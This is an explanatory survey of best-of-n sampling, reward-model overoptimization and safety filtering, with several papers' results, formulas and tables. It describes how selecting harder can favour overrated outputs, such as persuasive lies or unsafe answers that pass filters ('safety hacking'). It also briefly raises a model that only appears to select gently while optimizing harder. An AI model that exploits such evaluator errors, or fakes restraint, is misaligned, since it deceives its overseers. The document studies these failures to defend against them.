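Many systems combine a bar with best-of-n. They draw n candidates, discard those that a safety model flags as unsafe, and send the remaining one with the highest approval score. If a filter caught nine lies in ten and never rejected an honest reply, best-of-100 in the customer example would send a lie 1% of the time instead of 9.5%, and its true value would rise from −2.28 to 6.93. But this improvement shrinks as n grows, and best-of-1,000 would again send a lie 9.5% of the time.

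Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto study this failure in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026). They use the term safety hacking for choosing an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. It happens when the filter lets a few unsafe answers through by mistake and the ranking then places them above the safe ones.

The outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common at the very top of the ranking. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system picks an unsafe answer 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking can become almost certain at a large enough n even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

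In one simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe candidates are worth 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe ones. A single draw that passes the filter is unsafe 2.3% of the time. With n = 8,192 draws, the system picks an unsafe candidate 99.96% of the time. If the errors are equally large for both groups, unsafe choices disappear by n = 32. So a large n does harm here only if the unsafe candidates also have the most inflated scores.

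The effect was much smaller in real language models. A Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe. Among cases in which at least one answer passed the filter, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256.

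Extra draws lower this share by making it less likely that all the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, which happened in only 1.6% of cases by n = 256. But they also raise it by giving unsafe answers more chances to outscore safe ones, which happened in 11.7% of cases. With ShieldGemma as the filter, the total rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%, and the increase again came from unsafe answers outscoring safe ones.

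Changing the reward model reversed the trend. When Skywork ranked the same answers after the same filter, unsafe choices fell from 9.1% to 6.8%, because it tended to score safe answers highest. Extra draws can therefore make a filtered system safer or less safe, and the filter's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict which. The safety labels also come from another classifier, so they are imperfect. If Beaver tends to give high scores to answers that this classifier wrongly labels unsafe, part of the increase under Beaver could be measurement error.

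A designer can reduce the danger by choosing less aggressively among the answers that pass. In the simulation, one in 40 of these is unsafe, so a quantilizer that picks from their top half would choose an unsafe one at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of draws. Wachi and colleagues prove a similar limit for a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. But with Skywork and 256 draws, the softer rule chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score, because the highest-scoring answers were safer than those ranked below them in that case.

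## What happens to real quality as the number of candidates grows?

As best-of-n draws more candidates, real quality usually rises, peaks and then falls, even though the approval score keeps going up. A more accurate evaluator makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger n. The size of the fall depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes and on whether quality is measured as average value or as the share of comparisons won.

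### A large model in place of people

Measuring this curve with human judges is expensive because it requires detecting small differences at many values of n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the best of n answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the pick.

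The gold score first rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curve for best-of-n:

gold score = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL.

A single draw scores zero on this scale. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well.

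According to the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, quality falls slowly as n increases past the peak. If the peak is at n = 100, best-of-10 has 86% of the maximum gain, best-of-10,000 still has 74%, and the gain disappears only at about n = 5 million. In the customer example, by contrast, best-of-n does worse than imitation from n = 25 onwards, because the harm is rare and enormous.

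Larger proxies had a smaller β. If β halved and α stayed the same, the peak would be twice as high and would move from n = 100 to about 5 million. But both constants changed only roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each further improvement required multiplying the number of parameters. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

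Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the proxy's score overstates real quality. The first is random error. If the score equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of true value on average. This slows the gains but cannot reverse them. The second reason, which is needed to explain the fall in quality, is that the score becomes less reliable as selection moves towards unusual answers. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones are better, might keep giving higher scores for length after it has stopped helping.

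Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with β·log d in place of β·d, but needed much more KL divergence for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset.

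The gold model makes these experiments practical, but they can't detect errors that it shares with the proxy. If both models scored a persuasive lie highly, the curve would show an improvement. The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people really want.

### What more preference data buys

A recent experiment repeats this design with newer models and asks how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, begin with a simplified model in which the true values of the possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, they prove that

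gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula reflects how hard the system searches. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly ln n. The other quantity reflects how much information the evaluator has. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Searching harder than the data can support therefore adds nothing, and with a real reward model it risks overoptimization. The paper also proves that a well-designed set of comparisons can achieve gains of the same order. Together, the results suggest that the useful n grows at a rate between √M and M.

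In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference in fit between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for that proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

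Under either curve, extra data helps very slowly. A developer who has gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and wants the same gain again would need 150 million comparisons if the peak grows with log M, or about 1.2 billion if it grows with √(log M). The pattern also held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

### The best n for an imperfect score

These curves describe averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, Huang and colleagues prove limits on how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal rule that knows more than the score does. They use two quantities:

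- The **coverage coefficient**, C, is the density ratio of the ideal rule's choices, averaged over those choices. An assistant that always sends an excellent reply in the customer example has C ≈ 10, because excellent replies are about a tenth of the base distribution.
- The **mean-squared error**, ε², is the average of (score − true value)² over the base distribution. It measures the evaluator on ordinary candidates, before any selection.

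If true values lie between 0 and 1, and n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about

C · ln(1/ε) / n + √(n·ε²).

The coverage term, C·ln(1/ε)/n, falls as n grows. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the proposal distribution, and an ideal rule might favour some answers more strongly than that. This factor, the density ratio, averages C over the ideal rule's choices, so at most a fraction C/m of those choices can have a ratio above m. The part of the ideal rule that best-of-n can't reproduce therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

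The error term, √(n·ε²), grows with n, for the following reasons:

1. After selection, the average size of the score's error is the average of w·|error| over the base distribution, where w is the density ratio.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) · ε.
3. Because w never exceeds n and averages 1, the average of w² is at most n.

Suppose C = 10 and ε = 0.05. The two terms are then:

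| n | Coverage term | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how the bound changes, not the actual loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound that allows a shortfall of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

The two terms balance when n is about (C·ln(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which is 71 here. Halving the evaluator's error to 0.025 would raise this to about 130. A better evaluator therefore justifies more candidates, but designers seldom know C or ε for a particular prompt, so they can't calculate where the peak is.

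The expected hidden loss comes closest to the limit set by the error term when a mistake turns up about once in every n draws. In the customer example, the score overrates the lie by 110 points once in a thousand draws, so ε is about 3.5 points. At n = 10, the error term allows a loss of 11 points, but the expected hidden loss is 1.1. At n = 1,000, it allows 110, and the expected hidden loss is about 70.

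Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n sometimes cannot avoid these losses. For any n above a small minimum, they construct a problem with good coverage in which best-of-n falls short by about √(n·ε²). They also show that even a well-chosen n cannot guarantee a shortfall much below ε^(2/3). With good coverage, the limit for selection rules in general is closer to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two limits are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The paper describes a more complicated rule that reaches the lower limit.

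Best-of-n does much better if the ideal rule never makes any answer more than C times as likely as it was among the original proposals. The chance of missing every good answer then falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/C), so a modest n is enough and the error term stays small. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because an ideal rule can pick at random among the correct answers, raising all their probabilities by the same factor.

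### Four evaluators on school mathematics

To see whether real evaluators behave this way, Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of about a thousand school mathematics problems. Each language model wrote some 20,000 answers per problem, and the researchers repeatedly drew smaller batches from these. They used four reward models to choose the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single draw to best-of-8,192:

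| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini answers | Phi-3-Small answers | Mistral-7B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −3.1% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +1.2% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +5.7% | +58.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +5.9% | +63.7% |

With OASST, accuracy rose at first and then dropped below that of a single draw. With some of the stronger reward models, it never visibly fell. Selecting from the same 8,192 candidates made Mistral's accuracy 12% worse with one reward model and 64% better with another. The reward models differ in training data as well as size.

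The fall also occurs outside mathematics. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) used the same four reward models with n between 1 and 1,024. As n grew, quality typically peaked and then fell on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The same happened on AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, where they used Llama-RM to choose the answers and another reward model's scores as the true values.

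### Average value or comparisons won

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success differently. Their measure is the true win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is really better than an ordinary draw, with ties counting as half. If e is the evaluator's pairwise error, the share of ordinary pairs that it misorders, the shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most about

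n · e · ln(1/e) + (the part of the ideal rule that best-of-n cannot reproduce).

They also prove that no rule using only samples and scores can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still does harm, because the part of the bound that comes from misordering grows in proportion to n. With the 0.2% pairwise error of the customer example, that part reaches 1 at about n = 80, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

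The customer example shows how far the two measures of success can diverge:

| n | True win rate | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.19 |
| 10 | 76.7% | 5.88 |
| 38 | 90.6% | 3.92 |
| 100 | 86.0% | −2.28 |
| 1,000 | 35.0% | −60.3 |

The win rate peaks at n = 38, where the assistant's average value is already lower than plain imitation's. At n = 100 the assistant still wins 86% of comparisons, although nearly one reply in ten is a seriously harmful lie. The win rate stays high because every loss counts the same, whether the reply is slightly dull or disastrous.

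The two results don't contradict each other because one concerns average value and the other concerns win rate. The problems on which Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is suboptimal contain a few rare answers with very large errors, which greatly affect average value but barely affect the win rate. In tasks with right and wrong answers, where every mistake is equally bad, the two measures agree, and both papers support the conclusion that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

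The papers' measures of evaluator error can also diverge. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking and the pairwise error unchanged, but it could make the mean-squared error very large. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reorder them, producing a large pairwise error but a negligible mean-squared error.

Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is often the more natural measure, because people usually supply only comparisons and a numerical true value may not exist. This is a good argument when the task is to write a more pleasing essay, but a much weaker one when the concern is rare disasters, where the size of the loss matters most. The same paper also proves that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about average value.

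### When a few errors are enormous

Whether extra selection keeps improving real quality also depends on how quickly large scoring errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a very rich person can have a million times the average, but height is not, since nobody is even twice as tall as average.

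In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study threshold acceptance as the threshold rises, using a score that equals true value plus an independent error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted candidates grows without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, that average eventually returns to the base distribution's average, so the accepted candidates are on average no better than random draws despite their high scores.

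Suppose, for example, that true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a candidate passes if its true value plus error reaches 10. If the error follows the same distribution, a candidate that passes most likely has a true value and an error of about 5 each. Reaching 10 through error alone is far less likely, so selection keeps finding better candidates as the bar rises. Now suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error of 10 or more then occurs once in a thousand draws, while a true value of 10 or more occurs less than once in 10²³, so almost every candidate that passes does so because of a large error. The average true value of those that pass is about 1.3 with the bar at 3, but only 0.3 with the bar at 10 and 0.03 with the bar at 100.

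Heavy tails can thus make quality rise and then fall even if the score's errors are unrelated to how good the answers are. But heavy tails alone can't push quality below its starting level. If errors are independent of true value, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so favouring high scores never lowers the average. The drop below a single draw with OASST must therefore have another cause, the reward model's tendency to overrate wrong answers. The lie in the customer example is an extreme case of the same problem, with an error of fixed size and no heavy tail.

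Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty can fail to contain heavy-tailed errors. A trained policy can score above some huge level t with a probability of only c/t. This adds at least c to its average score, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. Best-of-n with a fixed n can't do this because its density ratios are capped.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only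 about two points above an average Llama reply, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e^(−1340), so sampling would practically never produce it.

These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers measured scores and not the gap between scores and true value. The independence assumption also probably fails in practice, as they acknowledge.

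More recent reward models show a similar pattern. Aouad and colleagues examined the scores their 70-billion-parameter model gave to 8,192 answers for each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. The experiment treats these scores as the truth, so it provides little evidence about errors in them.

Hsu and colleagues measured the upper tail separately for each prompt, but they use "heavy" to mean that many candidates score near the maximum, not that errors can be enormous, which their scale from 0 to 1 rules out. They assume that the share of candidates within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. When κ = 2, a tenth of all candidates score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with one in 10,000 when κ = 0.5. Their analysis favours taking the top score when high scores are rare, and a more cautious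 rule when many candidates score near the maximum.

Estimates of κ varied widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, even though the proposer and the reward model stayed the same. An n that works well on average may therefore be too small for one prompt and well past the peak for another.

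## Can a selection rule keep extra candidates from doing harm?

Several rules can, as long as the designer sets the selection pressure separately from the number of candidates. In best-of-n, a single number controls both, so once the true value of the selected answers peaks, spare computing power is better left unused. When the two are set separately, extra candidates only help the system apply the same rule more accurately. The designer still has to choose the pressure, usually without knowing the true value of the answers.

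### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called Inference-Time Pessimism. It has one setting, N, for the number of candidates and another, β, for how cautiously to treat the score. If R is the highest possible score, the rule works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the level L at which the candidates' average excess equals β. A candidate's excess is its score minus L, or zero if it scores below L.
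3. Draw up to N new candidates one at a time, and accept each with probability excess / (R − L).
4. If none passes, return one more draw without checking its score.

Suppose five candidates score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10. With β = 1, the level is 5, because the excesses are then 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3, which average 1. If the five scores represent the whole base distribution, the accepted answers are divided as follows:

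| β | Level L | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Score 7 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| 10 | −4.8 | 13.6% | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.6% | 25.6% |

A small β makes selection nearly the same as maximization, and a large β makes it nearly the same as imitation. At β = 1, one draw in five passes on average, so N should be several times 5.

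Now suppose the system draws 5,000 candidates and one in a thousand scores 10. The level stays near 5, so each of these high scorers has an excess of about 5, and the system returns one of them about 0.5% of the time, compared with 99% for best-of-5,000.

A candidate's density ratio w is its excess divided by β. If the lowest possible score is zero, w is at most 1 + R/β for any N. The ratio increases linearly with the score because the rule maximizes the expected score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence from the base distribution.

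The guarantee uses the coverage coefficient C and mean-squared error ε² from the analysis of best-of-n. If the system knows L exactly, the proof is short:

1. The score misjudges the ideal rule's average value by at most ε√C.
2. It misjudges the pessimistic rule's average value by at most ε√W, where W is the average of w² over the base distribution. This is never more than βW/2 + ε²/(2β).
3. No rule has a higher expected score minus βW/2 than the pessimistic one, so the ideal rule doesn't either.
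4. The pessimistic rule's true value therefore falls short of the ideal rule's by at most ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

This limit doesn't depend on N, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as candidates are added. Extra candidates only make the estimate of L more accurate and an acceptance more likely. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

The best choice of β is ε/√C, which limits the shortfall to 2ε√C. With C = 10 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer rarely knows C or ε, but setting β to double or half its best value weakens the guarantee by only an eighth. A fourfold error weakens it by more than half.

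In the customer example, the rule does best with β near 0.3, where it sends lies 1.7% of the time. Its true value is then 6.21, compared with 5.88 for best-of-n with the best choice of n and 6.92 for the 0.1-quantilizer. It does worse than the quantilizer because it favours the highest scores even among good candidates, and here the lie has the highest score.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single draw, with best-of-n before the slash and pessimism after it:

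| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Pessimism prevented most of the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with Llama-RM. Many of the gaps are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that in these experiments a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than pessimism or matched it with fewer draws.

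### A random pick from the top of the batch

Sriraman and Block's own rule penalizes only density ratios above a cap, M, that the designer chooses. It maximizes

expected score − R × (average of max(w − M, 0) over the base distribution).

The average in brackets is the amount of probability above the cap. Putting probability there can raise the expected score by at most R times that amount, and the penalty subtracts exactly R times that amount, so exceeding the cap never increases the expected score after the penalty. The solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, by Taylor's optimality theorem.

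To approximate a quantilizer, the system draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M of them (rounded up), and picks one of these at random. Each candidate has at most an M/N chance of being picked, so with N draws no answer can become more than M times as likely as it was in a single draw. This cap holds exactly, even for a small batch. When N is no larger than M, the system keeps only one candidate, so the method is the same as best-of-n.

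With M = 10, the customer example gives these true values:

| Candidates | Best-of-n | Random pick from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| 100 | −2.28 | 6.56 |
| 1,000 | −60.3 | 6.81 |

With more candidates, the random pick approaches the ideal quantilizer's 6.92. Lies stay at about 1%, and the improvement comes from sending fewer ordinary replies.

Sriraman and Block prove that the rule's shortfall in win rate is at most about M times the evaluator's pairwise error, plus the part of the ideal rule that lies above the cap, plus 1/N. They also prove that Inference-Time Pessimism, even with the best β, can have a win-rate shortfall arbitrarily many times larger, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores and not just on the order of the scores.

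The paper reports no experiments, and M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice for uses that don't require quality to hold up as N grows.

### Soft best-of-n and the shape of the scores

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) explains that the method's choices approach those of the best policy under a KL penalty as n grows. If the scores are evenly spread, a variant called Best-of-Poisson gets close to the same policy by picking the highest-scoring candidate from a batch of random size.

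Extra candidates therefore don't push soft best-of-n towards pure maximization, but its density ratios can be enormous. With scores from 0 to 10 and T = 1, a ratio can reach e^10, or about 22,000, whereas pessimism with β = 1 never exceeds 11. The difference matters when the evaluator greatly overrates something. Here is the share of lies in the customer example, given plenty of candidates, if the lie's score rises from 10 to 20:

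| Rule | Lie scores 10 | Lie scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, β = 0.302 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 1 | 4.9% | 99.9% |

Hsu and colleagues turn their analysis of how scores cluster near the maximum into a method called Best-of-Tails. For each prompt, it sets its weights somewhere between the exponential ones of soft best-of-n, for when high scores are rare, and more cautious ones that rise in a straight line:

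1. Draw N candidates and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Use the top √N or so to estimate κ, which is larger when more candidates crowd near the maximum.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
4. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)·score/T)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With T = 0.1 and exponential weights, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5. At the same T, the ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

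In the team's experiments, soft best-of-n typically peaked and then declined as N grew, just as best-of-n did. The linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the linear rule and avoided the decline. But Hsu and colleagues' formula for the linear rule omits the level L that Huang and colleagues subtract from each score, so even its greediest setting selects only weakly. This may partly explain why it levelled off early.

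The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. A more basic weakness is that κ describes the scores, not their errors. If a rare lie scores far above everything else, few candidates are near the top, and that is when Best-of-Tails selects most aggressively.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to keep best-of-n but subtract a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the evaluator usually sees. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this by training a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its squared error measures unfamiliarity. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same signal as a bonus to encourage exploration.

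A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and OASST scored them. The network had seen only answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
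| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three, including the two the network wasn't trained on. But on those two, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and didn't give the result in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Some of the gain from the penalty may therefore come from catching badly formatted answers, which are easy to recognize as unusual.

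The penalty's strength mattered less than which features the network had to predict. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was between 80% and 81% when the penalty made up 60% or 80% of the combined score. When the network had to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy never passed 75%. Accuracy was also slightly lower when the network predicted the features too well, apparently because it could then predict those of unusual answers.

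This method assumes that overrated answers look unfamiliar, but a fluent lie of a kind people often tell might look familiar. The selection is still best-of-n, so a lie that escapes the penalty can become up to n times as likely. Yu and colleagues prove that in a simplified linear model, their rule's shortfall becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's value as n grows, but the proof needs strong conditions on the errors. They expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but haven't tested it there.

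### Tuning on questions with known answers

A designer who can find the true value for a small sample of questions can tune the selection pressure directly. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called HedgeTune. Wang and colleagues extend it by also adjusting how much weight to give the proposer's own probabilities, and by combining several models. Their method scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the models' scores and adjusts the weights to maximize average true value on the sample.

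Wang and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice science questions, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. One version, equivalent to HedgeTune, could change only the reward model's weight and couldn't make it negative. Once the reward model's accuracy fell to 40%, about the level of guessing, this version set the weight to zero, so the system just sampled from the proposer. When they allowed negative weights, the tuning used even a bad reward model, by treating the answer it scored highest as probably wrong.

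In a second test, four small language models scored one another's answers to GSM8K questions, with weights tuned on 200 questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over batches of 20 to 200 candidates:

| Proposer | Single draw | Strongest best-of-n | Top tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
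| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-n are modest, and they disappear for Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four. Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' simplified analysis, four equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

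Tuning for mathematics takes little work because an answer key can check the results. To tune a customer assistant this way, with 200 prompts and 200 candidates each, people would have to check 40,000 replies. About 40 would be lies, enough to show the danger of relying on the score. Checking only one reply per prompt would probably reveal no lies. Either way, the tuning depends on later questions resembling the sample and on the checkers being able to recognize a lie.

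### Deriving q from a limit on error

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* aims to replace trial and error with a calculation. His system learns from examples that people have labelled, and it gives each plan a probability distribution over how good the plan might be instead of a single score. The "surprise" for a plan is the negative logarithm of the probability density the system gave to the plan's true value.

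A test on held-out examples gives an upper limit, B, on the average surprise over ordinary human plans. Gillen treats surprise as the hidden cost in Taylor's proof, adding a constant c to keep the cost from going negative. Selection can multiply the average cost by at most 1/q, so the average surprise after selection is at most (B + c)/q − c. The system chooses the distribution over plans that has the best worst case across all assignments of true values to plans that satisfy this limit.

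The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the system also avoids the very top of the ranking because its estimates there are too uncertain. If the designer knows only that the score is off by at most k on average, the result is always a quantilizer.

Getting a useful limit can take a lot of data. In the customer example, a quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if the designer can show that the average hidden cost is below 0.302. The true average is 0.11, but a single lie has a hidden cost of 110. With Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible errors, the designer would need about half a million checked replies to show this with 95% confidence. With a sharper inequality that also uses how much the errors vary, the designer would need about 10,000. Theoretical limits that need no held-out data can be loose too. Gillen cites one that guarantees only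 that a digit-recognition network's error rate is at most 16%, when the real rate is about 1.8%.

One commenter objected that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer, including the ordinary KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case. Showing that a rule is optimal in this sense therefore proves little without a reason to prepare for that particular worst case. Gillen agreed, but thought his version was the right one because it aims for high average value while guarding against plans the system overrates.

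Gillen himself also lists three problems. People can label only outcomes they can evaluate, so if they believe the lie, the held-out test will show no error. The limit also provides little information about situations absent from the training data. And a model trained to select gently might learn only to appear to do so while optimizing harder.

Another commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to select slightly harder, since each small step does little extra damage, and would notice only after they had gone too far. Gillen hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. He conceded that his method would sharply limit what a system can do until researchers get much better at teaching it what people value. He also conceded that this limit would give developers a reason to bypass the method.

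## How far does the evaluator's accuracy limit the gains?

When answers are either right or wrong, the evaluator's false positives set a ceiling on accuracy that drawing more candidates can't raise. This ceiling applies to unit tests and model judges, which can accept wrong answers, but not to proof checkers, which accept no wrong proofs. On questions of judgement, such as which of two research ideas is more promising, the best models have so far done little better than guessing.

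### Finding a right answer and sending one

Suppose a model solves a hard problem with probability p each time it tries. The hit rate, or the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, the hit rate is 63% at n = 100 and 95% at n = 300. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using the average p for a set of problems gives a hit rate that is far too high. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model gets 27% of its attempts right on 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

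The system can send only one answer, so it also needs a verifier to pick it out. A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate, τ, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A single attempt is right and accepted with probability τp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

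τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 1%, τ = 95% and f = 5%, only 16% of accepted answers are right. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1 before verification, so a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in 20 still lets through about five for every right one. If f falls to 0.1%, 91% of accepted answers are right. For an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong, f has to be below about 0.96%, slightly less than p.

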